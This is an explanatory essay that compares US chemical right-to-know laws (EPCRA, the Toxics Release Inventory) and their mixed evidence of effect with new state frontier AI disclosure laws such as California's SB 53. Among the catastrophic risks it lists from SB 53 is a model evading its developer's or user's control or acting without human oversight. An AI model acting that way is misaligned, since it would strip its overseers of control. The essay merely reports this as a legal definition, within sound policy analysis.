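# Community right-to-know as a template for public disclosure of AI hazards

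## What do community right-to-know laws for chemicals require?

Community right-to-know laws require companies to report the hazardous substances they keep and release. The laws also make much of that information public. The main American one is the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA), which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs with state and local bodies. California, New York and Illinois have since imposed disclosure duties on developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These newer laws can be compared with chemical reporting, which has used fixed forms and thresholds for forty years. People have long disagreed about how much of the chemical information the public should see.

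In 1984, toxic gas escaped from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killing at least 3,700 people and injuring more than 500,000, according to EPA's *Guide to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (2025). The next year, a release from a sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 134 people. Congress passed EPCRA to prepare American communities for such accidents.

EPCRA contains four main reporting duties, and the Clean Air Act adds a fifth, the risk management plan. Most EPCRA reports go to two kinds of body that the same law created. Each governor appoints a state emergency response commission, which appoints a local emergency planning committee for every planning district. *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* (2017), the statute's text in the U.S. Code, requires each local committee to include elected officials, police, firefighters, health and hospital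 staff, journalists, community groups and plant owners. The committee must also hold public meetings on its emergency plan and respond to public comments.

### Notice of extremely hazardous substances

EPA keeps a list of 355 "extremely hazardous substances", according to its *Summary of EPCRA Regulations and Stakeholder Responsibilities* (2022). Each has its own threshold planning quantity, between 1 and 10,000 pounds. Once a site holds that much of a listed substance, it has 60 days to notify the state commission and the local committee, and to name an employee to take part in emergency planning. It must report relevant changes within 30 days and answer the committee's questions promptly. A governor or state commission can also apply these requirements to sites below the threshold, after public notice and a chance to comment.

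The notice contains little more than a statement that the site falls under the Act. Its purpose is to start emergency planning by the local committee. The committee must write a plan that identifies the sites, the routes used to transport the substances, and nearby places, such as hospitals, that add to the danger or are exposed to it. The plan must also explain how officials will judge which area and population a release would affect, how the public will learn of it, and how people will evacuate. The committee reviews the plan at least once a year, and anyone may read it on request. The 60-day notice is not on the statute's list of documents open to the public.

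### The yearly inventory

The inventory duty covers a much wider range of substances, about 800,000 chemicals, products and mixtures by EPA's estimate. A substance is covered if workplace safety law requires the site to have a safety data sheet for it, the standard document on a chemical's properties and health effects. For most hazardous chemicals the duty begins at 10,000 pounds on site, but for extremely hazardous substances it begins at 500 pounds or the threshold planning quantity, whichever is lower.

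Facilities must make two filings, both of which go to the state commission, the local committee and the local fire department. The first is a one-time submission of the data sheets or a list of the chemicals, which the statute requires within three months. The second is an inventory form covering the previous calendar year, due every year by March 1. States generally require the detailed version of this form, known as Tier II, which gives each chemical's name, maximum and average daily amounts (in ranges), manner of storage and location on site. The fire department can also ask for more information or an inspection.

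To see the form, a member of the public must submit a written request about one particular site, and the commission or committee has 45 days to respond. If neither body already holds the form and the site stores less than 10,000 pounds of the chemical, the requester must explain why they need the information, and officials may decline to obtain it. The owner can have the chemical's location on the site kept from the public and can withhold its identity as a trade secret, though the form must still give its general class, and a doctor treating an exposed patient can obtain the name.

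The local committee advertises all this once a year in local newspapers. An older EPA page, *Community Right-to-Know*, described the information as available "during normal working hours" from the committee or the commission. Residents have a real right to the information, but few are likely to find it by accident, because access depends on reading the notices column and visiting an office.

### Notice of an accidental release

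More than 1,000 substances have a reportable quantity, which ranges from 1 to 5,000 pounds released within 24 hours. A site that releases that much must immediately notify, usually by telephone, the state commission and the local committee's emergency coordinator for any area the release is likely to affect. The caller gives the substance and an estimate of the amount, when the release began and how long it lasted, whether it went into air, water or land, the known health risks, and the precautions people should take. The federal Superfund law also requires the site to call the National Response Center, a federal office.

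The site must send a written follow-up as soon as practicable, with updated facts and an account of what it did to contain the release. The public can see this follow-up on request. The site cannot claim trade secrecy for release notices, and a manager who knowingly fails to give notice can go to prison for up to two years on a first conviction. One large gap is that the duty does not apply when a release exposes only people on the site, so a release that injures workers but stays within the site may produce no EPCRA notice.

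### The Toxics Release Inventory

The fourth duty, reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), covers routine pollution as well as accidents. The TRI includes more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories. A site must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees, and in one year manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or "otherwise uses" more than 10,000 pounds. Some chemicals that persist in the environment have far lower thresholds. EPA (1999) set the threshold for dioxins at 0.1 gram.

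Whether a site must file depends on how much of a chemical it handles, not how much it releases. A factory that uses 9,000 pounds of an ordinary listed solvent doesn't have to file even if all of it evaporates, while one that uses 11,000 pounds must file even if almost none escapes.

Firms must send the form to EPA and the state by July 1, covering the previous calendar year. It lists how much of each chemical entered air, water and land, and how much the site recycled, treated or sent elsewhere. A senior official at the firm must certify that the form is accurate and complete. But the Act does not require new measurements, and a firm without readily available data may use "reasonable estimates". As a result, many of the numbers in the public database may be firms' own estimates.

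This is the only EPCRA report that the public gets without asking. The 1986 statute required EPA to put the data in a computer database open to anyone, and access is now free and online. The data come out after a delay. EPA (2025) published preliminary 2024 data for more than 21,000 sites on August 5, 2025, and EPA's release schedule shows the fuller national analysis of 2023 appearing only later that month.

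Anyone may petition EPA to add a chemical to the TRI list or remove one, and EPA must act on the petition or explain its refusal within 180 days. Citizens can also sue a firm that fails to file its TRI report.

### The risk management plan

Under Clean Air Act rules, a site must send EPA a risk management plan if it holds more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances in a process. The site must revise and resubmit the plan every five years. The rules cover about 11,500 sites, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on changes it proposed in 2026.

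EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule Overview* divides the required program into hazard assessment, prevention and emergency response. The hazard assessment includes a history of accidents from the past five years, including those that did harm only on-site, because EPA says they point to safety problems that could later cause an off-site release. This history partly fills the gap in the EPCRA release notice, but only for sites that have to file a plan. The assessment also includes a worst-case scenario (a standard estimate of how far harm would reach if the site's largest vessel released its contents) and milder alternative scenarios.

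The plans were meant for public use, but the United States later restricted access to the worst-case scenarios. A 2024 rule required sites to give out certain hazard information on request. In 2026, EPA proposed ending that requirement and supplying limited information through its own online tool instead.

### One plant's filings

A hypothetical plant with 60 workers makes cleaning products. For years it has kept 15,000 pounds of a solvent on site and processed 30,000 pounds a year. On January 10 it takes its first delivery of a toxic gas, which it will store in a 20,000-pound tank. The gas is on both the extremely hazardous list and the TRI list. Its threshold planning quantity is 100 pounds, and its reportable quantity is 10 pounds.

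The plant's inventory form is due on March 1. It lists the solvent but not the gas, because it covers last year. The local committee learns of the gas from the plant's 60-day notice, which is due by March 11. The plant must also name a coordinator by then, such as its safety manager. By April 10 it must send the safety data sheet for the gas to the committee, the state commission and the fire department. The committee then revises its emergency plan because there is a school half a mile downwind. The tank is also large enough to require a risk management plan, so the plant works out a worst-case release and files the plan with EPA. On July 1 the plant submits its TRI form, which again covers only the solvent.

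One night in September, a valve fails and 40 pounds of gas, four times the reportable quantity, drift over the fence. The shift manager phones the committee's coordinator, the state commission and the National Response Center, and the facility sends a written follow-up over the next few weeks. If the leak hurt anyone, the facility must also include it in its accident history.

The gas first appears on an inventory form the following March. The TRI form for the year of the leak is due that July, and it counts the 40 pounds in the year's total releases to air. Someone who relies on the public database will therefore see the September leak about eleven months late, and only as part of an undated annual total. A neighbor who knows to ask for the follow-up notice can read a full account within weeks.

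### Preparing for an emergency and pressing the firm

The filings serve two purposes, which are easy to confuse because one Act contains both. EPA's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (2025), a short fact sheet, gives the goal as preparing communities for chemical accidents and protecting them. The 60-day notice, the inventory and the telephone call all serve that goal. Firefighters who know what is in a tank can bring the right equipment, and a school that has practiced sheltering indoors will do it faster.

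Figures from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) are at least seven months old, so they are of no help in a fire. Congress's stated purposes for the release forms include informing people, assisting research and helping to develop regulations, but not putting pressure on companies. President Clinton expressed that purpose more plainly in a 1995 memorandum, which the U.S. Code reprints beneath the TRI provisions. He described right-to-know as "a strong incentive for businesses to find their own ways of preventing pollution". The idea is that a plant manager who must publish the plant's releases every year, next to those of competitors, will want to reduce them. Whether releases fell for that reason is an empirical question.

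Emergency planning and public pressure call for different kinds of information. An emergency planner quickly needs detailed information about one place, and it matters little whether anyone else reads it. Figures meant to put pressure on firms can be late and fairly rough, but they have to be public, comparable between firms and published often enough to show a trend. The risk management plan can serve both purposes, since a worst-case scenario helps a planner draw an evacuation zone and may also shame a firm into using a smaller tank.

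A disclosure about AI could likewise serve one purpose but not the other. If a developer reports an incident confidentially to a state office, officials may be better prepared, but the developer faces no public pressure. A published safety policy lets outsiders compare companies, but it may contain nothing that a hospital or power company could act on.

### Four terms from AI

The state laws define a *frontier model* as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training means adjusting a model on large amounts of data until it performs well. Like the TRI trigger, this threshold measures scale rather than harm.

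A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do such a thing and how well. For example, evaluators might ask the model to break into a practice computer network and count how often it succeeds. A chemical plant can check its delivery records to see what it has in stock, but a developer has to test for what its model can do, and a model's failure on a test does not prove that it lacks the capability.

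A *safeguard* is a measure that makes a dangerous capability less likely to cause harm. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, add a filter that blocks them, or restrict who can use the model.

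## Did publishing toxic releases reduce them?

The TRI became a model for other laws because the releases that firms reported fell. *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?* (Brookings, 2002) reports a 46 percent drop between 1988 and 1999, while the economy grew. Many people credited publication rather than new rules or penalties, and by 1997 EPA was ranking the TRI among the most effective environmental requirements ever. Congress and the states added dozens of other disclosure rules in those years. The case for copying the TRI for AI depends on publication having caused the drop, but the evidence that it did is much weaker than the TRI's reputation suggests.

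### The fall in reported releases

Estimates of the fall in reported releases vary. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003) gives 40 to 43 percent for the same eleven years. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) gives more than 45 percent by 1994, and *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* (Brett, 2024), a law review article, gives 58 percent by 2005. These figures are hard to reconcile, since they imply that releases barely changed between 1994 and 1999. They probably cover different chemicals. The list grew from about 300 substances in 1987 to more than 600 by 1995, and EPA also removed a few.

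The comparisons start in 1988 because few researchers trust the figures for 1987, the first year of reporting. In the Massachusetts data that Bui and Mayer used, reported releases fell by almost 40 percent from 1987 to 1988. Some firms may not yet have known how to estimate their releases, and others may have overstated them at first so they could report a quick improvement. Either problem could have inflated the 1988 figures too, though nobody can say by how much.

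Researchers also can't compare toxic releases before and after the law, because nobody tracked them nationally until 1987. Carbon dioxide from power plants allows a better test. Since 2010, plants that emit more than 25,000 tons a year have had to report to the EPA, which publishes the figures. The Department of Energy already had data on plants above and below that line, which made it possible to compare the two groups before and after publication began. The Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) did so and found that disclosure affected emission rates. This is useful evidence that publication can matter, but it doesn't show what happened to toxic chemicals in the 1990s.

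### Estimates, relabeling and other rules

Because the Act lets firms estimate their releases, reported releases may fall even when pollution does not. Brett cites early research in which true releases were up to 2.5 times the reported amounts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared firms' reports with readings from EPA's air monitors. When firms reported large drops, the monitors did not always record similar ones.

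De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large data sets, these digits follow Benford's law. The digit d comes first with probability log10(1 + 1/d), so about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Invented or carelessly guessed numbers often don't fit this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit it, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not estimating those two heavily regulated chemicals accurately.

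Later work is more favorable to the self-reported data. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the lead figures became more accurate. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) tested total releases from 7,684 sites in flood-prone areas, found that they fitted the law closely, and inferred that the data contain no widespread errors or manipulation. That inference goes too far, because the first digits would still follow Benford's law if every firm reported half of its releases. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant doesn't change the pattern. A total can also hide inaccurate figures for one chemical. Monitors can catch both problems, but the 2024 paper did not compare its data with monitor readings.

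Firms could also lower their figures without polluting less. Brett describes "paper changes", in which firms redefined a process so that they no longer had to report it, switched estimation methods, or moved releases to another company. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998), one of the studies behind this argument, found that chemical firms cut releases on their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere and generated as much toxic waste as before. It seems harsh to call this a paper change, because waste sent to a treatment plant may do less harm than waste released from a chimney, and people living near the factory probably benefit. Still, the improvement is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

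Another problem is that the register counts pounds released, regardless of how toxic the chemical is. As Brookings points out, a firm could lower its total by greatly reducing releases of a fairly safe substance but not of a very dangerous one, or by switching to an unlisted chemical that was more toxic. Cars, trucks and small businesses, the largest sources of toxic air pollution, did not have to report.

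Other changes in the same years may also have reduced releases. Massachusetts lost almost a third of its manufacturing jobs between 1988 and 1992, and factories that closed stopped releasing chemicals. Firms across the country agreed, under a voluntary program called 33/50, to cut certain listed chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The government was also regulating ordinary air pollutants, such as sulfur oxides and particulates.

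Bui's study of petroleum refineries is the most careful attempt to separate these causes. She linked each refinery's TRI reports from 1987 to 1995 with confidential Census data on its materials, products and spending. Refineries' reported toxic releases to air fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1995, while the industry's output rose from 14.6 million to 16 million barrels a day. Refineries also shifted toward gasoline and jet fuel, which tend to be associated with higher releases. They used more of the toxic materials that Bui could track, such as toluene and sulfuric acid, yet reported releasing less of them. Releases to water rose by about half, but this increase was less than 3 million pounds, while releases to air fell by 42 million pounds. Bui concluded that the refineries had become cleaner, which is evidence that at least part of the national decline was real.

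But she doubted that publication was the main cause. Toxic releases to air rose and fell with ordinary air pollution. They were lower where refineries spent more on controlling ordinary pollutants, and they depended on whether the county faced stricter air rules. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet a smog rule may also catch toxic chemicals, so other laws may have produced improvements that appeared in the register.

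### Residents

If publishing the figures changed what firms did, somebody had to read them and act on them. That could have been residents, investors, regulators and courts, or the firms' own managers. The phrase "community right-to-know" brings residents to mind, and they have the most to gain from cleaner air.

If residents cared about the figures, homes near plants that reported large cuts should have risen in value. Bui and Mayer tested this in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes, using price indexes built from repeat sales of the same houses. Prices did not change significantly when the first figures came out, or later when reported releases fell. With 95 percent confidence, even an unusually large cut raised prices by no more than 0.5 percent. The result was the same where many people read newspapers. Buyers did not seem to have anticipated the figures either, since earlier price changes did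 not predict them.

Houses were cheaper in ZIP codes with more toxic releases, but the relationship disappeared when Bui and Mayer followed the same ZIP codes over time. Something else about industrial neighborhoods was probably keeping prices down, which a simpler study would have mistaken for an effect of the releases.

Residents might have little influence over toxic releases because moving and organizing a campaign are both expensive, and a campaign's benefits also go to people who did nothing to help. Factory owners don't lose money when nearby homes lose value, and might even benefit from cheaper land for expansion. Bui and Mayer found that cuts in releases were unrelated to the characteristics that make a community able or willing to organize.

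Their result has limits. A ZIP code is large enough that averaging could hide an effect on the few streets closest to a plant. Buyers may also have assumed that EPA's other rules already protected them. House prices are also an indirect measure of pressure, since they don't reflect residents' complaints to the plant manager. Brett cites research showing larger cuts in releases in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which fits the idea that organized citizens had some effect.

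The figures reached the press. The *Los Angeles Times* printed a list of the biggest polluters with their addresses and the health effects of what they released. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012), a study of 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009, found that a plant's emissions got more press coverage when there were more newspapers nearby. Residents were far more likely to see the data in a local paper than in EPA's database.

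### Investors

Investors seem to have reacted to the first release of the data, in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about firms with higher reported releases. Konar and Cohen (1997), whom Brett discusses, found that the firms with the largest stock price drops later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. These two studies make up much of the case that publication reduced emissions through the stock market.

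Their method is the event study. Researchers usually start by using a stock's past behavior to predict its return on the day of the news:

predicted return = α + β × (return of the whole market that day)

They then subtract this prediction from the actual return and average the difference, called the "abnormal return", across firms to see whether the news had an effect.

Bui found a flaw in how earlier studies judged the significance of that average. They treated firms' abnormal returns as independent, but all the TRI figures came out on the same day, so any other news that day could have moved many of the stocks together. Suppose the abnormal returns of 100 firms each have variance σ² and a correlation of 0.1 with one another. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + 99 × 0.1)/100, almost eleven times the σ²/100 calculated by assuming independence. The true margin of error is more than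 three times as wide, so a drop that looked significant may be chance.

When Bui corrected for this, she found no significant abnormal returns for petroleum companies. But *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (Connors, Johnston and Gao, 2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that the market's reaction differed among them, so Hamilton's result may still hold for some firms.

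Even so, a real drop in share price might not have been enough to make a company change its factory. Brett notes that the price falls were short-lived, while cutting toxic releases often requires expensive new equipment. A company has little reason to rebuild a production line over a loss that its shareholders soon recover.

### Regulators and courts

There is somewhat better evidence that publication helped governments to act. Bui grouped states by what they had added to the federal register. Some added nothing, some offered help such as technical advice, education or grants, and others set statewide goals of cutting listed chemicals by 10 to 70 percent. Refineries in states with such goals had significantly lower toxic releases for their size than refineries elsewhere. Bui concluded that publication, where it had an effect, most probably worked by giving state and local governments the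 data they needed for stricter regulation. Her comparison can't prove this, because states that set goals may have differed in other ways, and she classified states by their laws as of 1999, after the period she studied.

Research on state programs is mixed. Grant and Jones (2004), in *Do Manufacturers Pollute Less Under the Regulation-Through-Information Regime?*, examined whether plants perform differently in states that fund right-to-know programs. Brett quotes their conclusion that such programs "probably never had any net impact" on manufacturers' performance as evidence that the TRI failed. But the TRI is federal and covered plants in every state, so a comparison between states can measure the effect of extra state funding but not of the TRI itself.

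Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2010) found that health risks fell most in states that did a lot to analyze and share the data. This is hard to reconcile with Grant and Jones's findings. Perhaps states that explain which chemicals are dangerous reduce health risks without much reducing the total pounds released.

Courts seem to have played only a small part in any reduction. Bui and Mayer found little sign in reported cases from 1987 to 1996 that anyone had successfully used TRI data to sue a polluter. Most of the TRI cases that courts resolved concerned companies that had failed to file their forms. The law let citizens enforce disclosure, but they needed some other law to bring a claim over what a company disclosed.

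### The firm's own managers

The most favorable account of the TRI hardly depends on outsiders reading the data. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in 2001 that the register let firms measure their own performance and compare it with their competitors'. Before 1987, as Brett explains, companies reported to different permit offices in different units. A water permit might cover chemical oxygen demand and an air permit the total weight of organic vapors, so nobody added up how much of each chemical a plant was releasing. The new form required companies to calculate that total. EPA estimated in 2002 that each form took just under 20 hours to complete and cost only about $1,100.

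A manager who sees such a total for the first time may be embarrassed by it, or may realize that the company is paying for materials it throws away. The chemical company Monsanto promised dramatic cuts soon after the law passed. This explanation is plausible, and it would explain how a register could work even if few residents looked at it. But the evidence is mostly individual cases, with no comparison group. Brett adds that all the success stories come from the register's first years and suggests that disclosure may work best when the information is new. If so, the benefit came largely from making firms count their releases for the first time.

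### Disclosure with a legal consequence

Brett concludes that disclosure mostly fails to change behavior unless a legal mechanism adds further pressure. The best example is California's Proposition 65, which makes businesses warn customers about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Consumers mostly ignore the warnings, but companies have reformulated many products, partly because they could be sued and partly because state officials press them to stop using the chemicals. The state's list has also given other regulators a ready-made set of chemicals to restrict.

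The National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects, works in a similar way. A full study can take more than four years. Agencies often reduce a project's effects to qualify for a shorter review. Brett thinks agencies respond much more to the burden of the study than to the information in it.

This argument is partly circular. Brett defines disclosure laws as those that impose no burden beyond disclosure, then explains their successes by the further burdens that some of them impose anyway. Her claim that the TRI isn't causing firms to cut pollution is also stronger than the evidence allows. Bui thought that publication had contributed to a real decline, although other regulation caused much of it. It is fairer to say that the TRI's effect was probably modest and that nobody has measured it well.

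Brett's own survey includes a success that is harder to explain by legal pressure. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send customers a yearly report on what their water contains. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) found that mailing the reports cut suppliers' total violations by 30 to 44 percent and their health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Customers told EPA that the reports were confusing. Suppliers may have acted because they feared complaints, or because preparing the report made them monitor their water more closely.

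These reports differ from the TRI in ways that may account for the result. They go directly to the people who drink the water, so readers don't have to search a database. Drinking water also has legal limits, so a reader can see that a supplier has broken one without understanding the chemistry, whereas a TRI total, such as 40,000 pounds, comes with no limit for comparison.

### The conditions for success, and AI

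Mary Graham, whose account of the TRI's early years Brett draws on, wrote *Disclosure Dilemmas* (2023) in response to promises of greater transparency that seven AI companies had made to the Biden administration. She thought transparency was a reasonable place to start but warned that it was "no quick fix". Companies may publish information that nobody can understand or use, and customers may have no safer product to switch to. Disclosure rules also come out of political bargaining, so they can favor some companies over others.

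Her main historical example is financial reporting. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first require standardized reports, and they left out railroads and banks. The laws improved over decades because investors found the data useful, accountants and auditors made a living from it, and repeated crises led Congress to tighten the rules. The TRI had a weaker group of users. The Environmental Defense Fund once ran a website called Scorecard that presented the figures in a form residents could read, but it and most other groups have given up such work. EPA considered itself "not in the retail information business".

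For AI, Graham recommends that regulators keep checking whether disclosures work, update the rules often and enforce them. Verifying the disclosures may be especially hard. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their models' training data. Outsiders who can only query the finished model cannot reliably check most of those descriptions, whereas De Marchi and Hamilton could at least compare factories' reports with measurements of the air outside.

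The chemical and water cases suggest several conditions for a disclosure law that changes behavior:

- Someone who reads the disclosure can impose a cost, as state regulators could on refineries and private plaintiffs could under Proposition 65.
- Readers have a standard to judge it by, such as a legal limit or a comparable figure from another firm.
- The information reaches people who can use it, either directly or through a group with the money to keep explaining it.
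- Outsiders can check at least some of it.

No single case proves that all four conditions are necessary. The TRI met them only in part. Its figures were comparable but didn't measure danger, and monitors could check some of the reports. It did make companies count their releases, and a law requiring AI developers to report test results for a particular dangerous capability could likewise lead a developer to test for it for the first time.

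## What do state frontier AI laws make public?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier AI developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of how they assessed each new model for severe risks. It took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are broadly similar. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois won't require developers to publish a safety policy or undergo an outside audit until January 1, 2028.

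California settled on disclosure in SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He vetoed it because of objections from the tech industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 1047 had originally included third-party audits, which SB 53 leaves out. A California State Assembly analysis called an early draft of SB 53 a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to make the largest developers safe and accountable.

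According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, SB 53 is supposed to make companies produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later laws. Chemical reporting mostly lacked this purpose. The evidence is meant to ease a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

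### Who must disclose, and which risks count

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes operations used to modify the model later. Most of the duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

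The risk disclosures all concern *catastrophic risk*. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
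- evaded the control of its developer or user

These thresholds are high. A model that stole $500 million from a bank on its own would cause only half the loss the definition requires. The definition also leaves out information from a model if people can already find it in a similar form elsewhere.

A developer can tell from its computing operations and revenue whether the law covers it, but it has to judge for itself whether a risk is foreseeable and material. Two developers with equally dangerous models could reach different conclusions.

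By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of who is covered. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company falls under the law. The Legislature would have to pass any change.

### The four documents

The table shows the main documents under the three laws. The timing follows SB 53 unless the table names another state.

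| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers (in Illinois, from 2028) | Reviewed at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | Large frontier developers; in California, smaller frontier developers publish a shorter version | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions |
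| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The state only; California exempts it from public-records requests |
| Audit report | Large frontier developers in Illinois, which must hire an independent auditor | Yearly from 2028; published within 30 days after the developer receives it | The public and the state get a redacted copy; the public also gets a summary, and state officials may ask to see the full report |

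Developers must post the first two documents "clearly and conspicuously" on their own websites, so anyone can read them without submitting a written request, as they would have to for a chemical inventory. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to file these documents with the state or to use a standard form. To compare companies, a reader has to visit each website and work out how the documents correspond.

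### Why a published framework is binding

A *frontier AI framework* is the document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the developer's capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous capability at which it will take further steps), its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and how it prevents theft of its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). New York requires more detail.

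California's law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. A developer only has to describe "how [it] approaches" each topic, so one that said it rarely used outside evaluators might well comply.

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and it penalizes developers that violate their own. This makes a developer's voluntary commitments legally binding, even though no legislator or regulator wrote them.

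This gives developers a reason to promise less, because stricter promises carry more legal risk. Suppose one company commits in its framework to having outside experts test every new model for at least four weeks before release. If it releases a model after two weeks of testing, it has broken the law. A competitor that commits only to "consult outside experts where appropriate" could release its model with no outside testing, and the state would struggle to prove a violation.

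A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This seems to allow it to drop a promise on March 1, release a model on March 10 and announce the change on March 31. A court might reject that reading, because the law also requires developers to publish the framework that applies to their models. Either way, readers would eventually see both versions and the company's reasons, which was not guaranteed when frameworks were voluntary.

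In SB 53, the Legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law also accepts a *system card*, a document that developers often release with a model to describe its abilities and tests, as long as it contains the required information. In 2026 a developer that already published a framework and system cards could therefore comply largely by continuing to do so. The main change was that it could now be fined for breaking its promises or misdescribing its risks.

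### What a transparency report can leave out

Frontier developers must publish a *transparency report* with each new or substantially modified model. For smaller frontier developers, the report contains little about danger. They must give a website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

SB 53 also requires large developers to include in their reports summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their frameworks. Of the law's required disclosures, these summaries come closest to showing what a particular model can do. But the law does not require developers to run any particular test or publish scores. A company might report only that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and that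 the model stayed below the company's threshold. Readers would not learn how close the model came to the threshold, or whether another company would have set it lower.

Readers can judge each developer's report against that developer's own framework, but SB 53 gives them hardly any way to compare developers with one another, the way they can compare plants in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

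One rule limits how selective a summary can be by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. A report saying that outside evaluators had found no serious problems, when one had warned against release, would probably violate the rule. The rule does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

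### Redactions and public records

SB 53 allows developers to redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Chemical law lets a treating doctor obtain the name of a chemical withheld as a trade secret, but SB 53 gives nobody outside the company a similar right to see the text it redacts. The law also doesn't require the developer to send the state an unredacted copy. The Attorney General could demand one in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that the company had redacted too much.

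There is a good argument for allowing redactions on public safety grounds, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help someone else do the same. But a company could use the same grounds to hide an embarrassing result, and a reader would find it hard to tell the difference. The law's reliance on summaries may matter more than redactions, since a developer doesn't have to justify leaving a detail out of a summary.

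Some information goes only to the state. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government files: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports from whistleblowers. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits, and the Legislature found that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

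The internal-use summaries have the tightest protection. They go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know". The law expressly lets officials share incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but it has no such provision for the summaries. The public can request a facility's chemical inventory, but not an AI company's assessment of the models it uses internally.

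SB 53 also gives special protection to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to journalists. From 2027, the Attorney General must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about these cases. Illinois's SB 315 may go further, because it bars retaliation for good-faith disclosure of a violation and does not specify who must receive it. That might protect an employee who went to the press.

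### Penalties

In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity of the violation. Violations include missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. New York and Illinois have similar penalties.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a smaller share for the biggest developers, though a court could count several violations. Developers may worry more about bad publicity or an investigation.

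Smaller frontier developers must publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause does not mention them, so the state cannot use it to fine them if they don't comply. Citizens can sue over a missing TRI report, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so enforcement depends on an office with many other priorities.

### The Illinois audit

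Unlike California, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer, and may not accept a fee that depends on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and make no copies.

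The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting requirements. It must also explain any material departures, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

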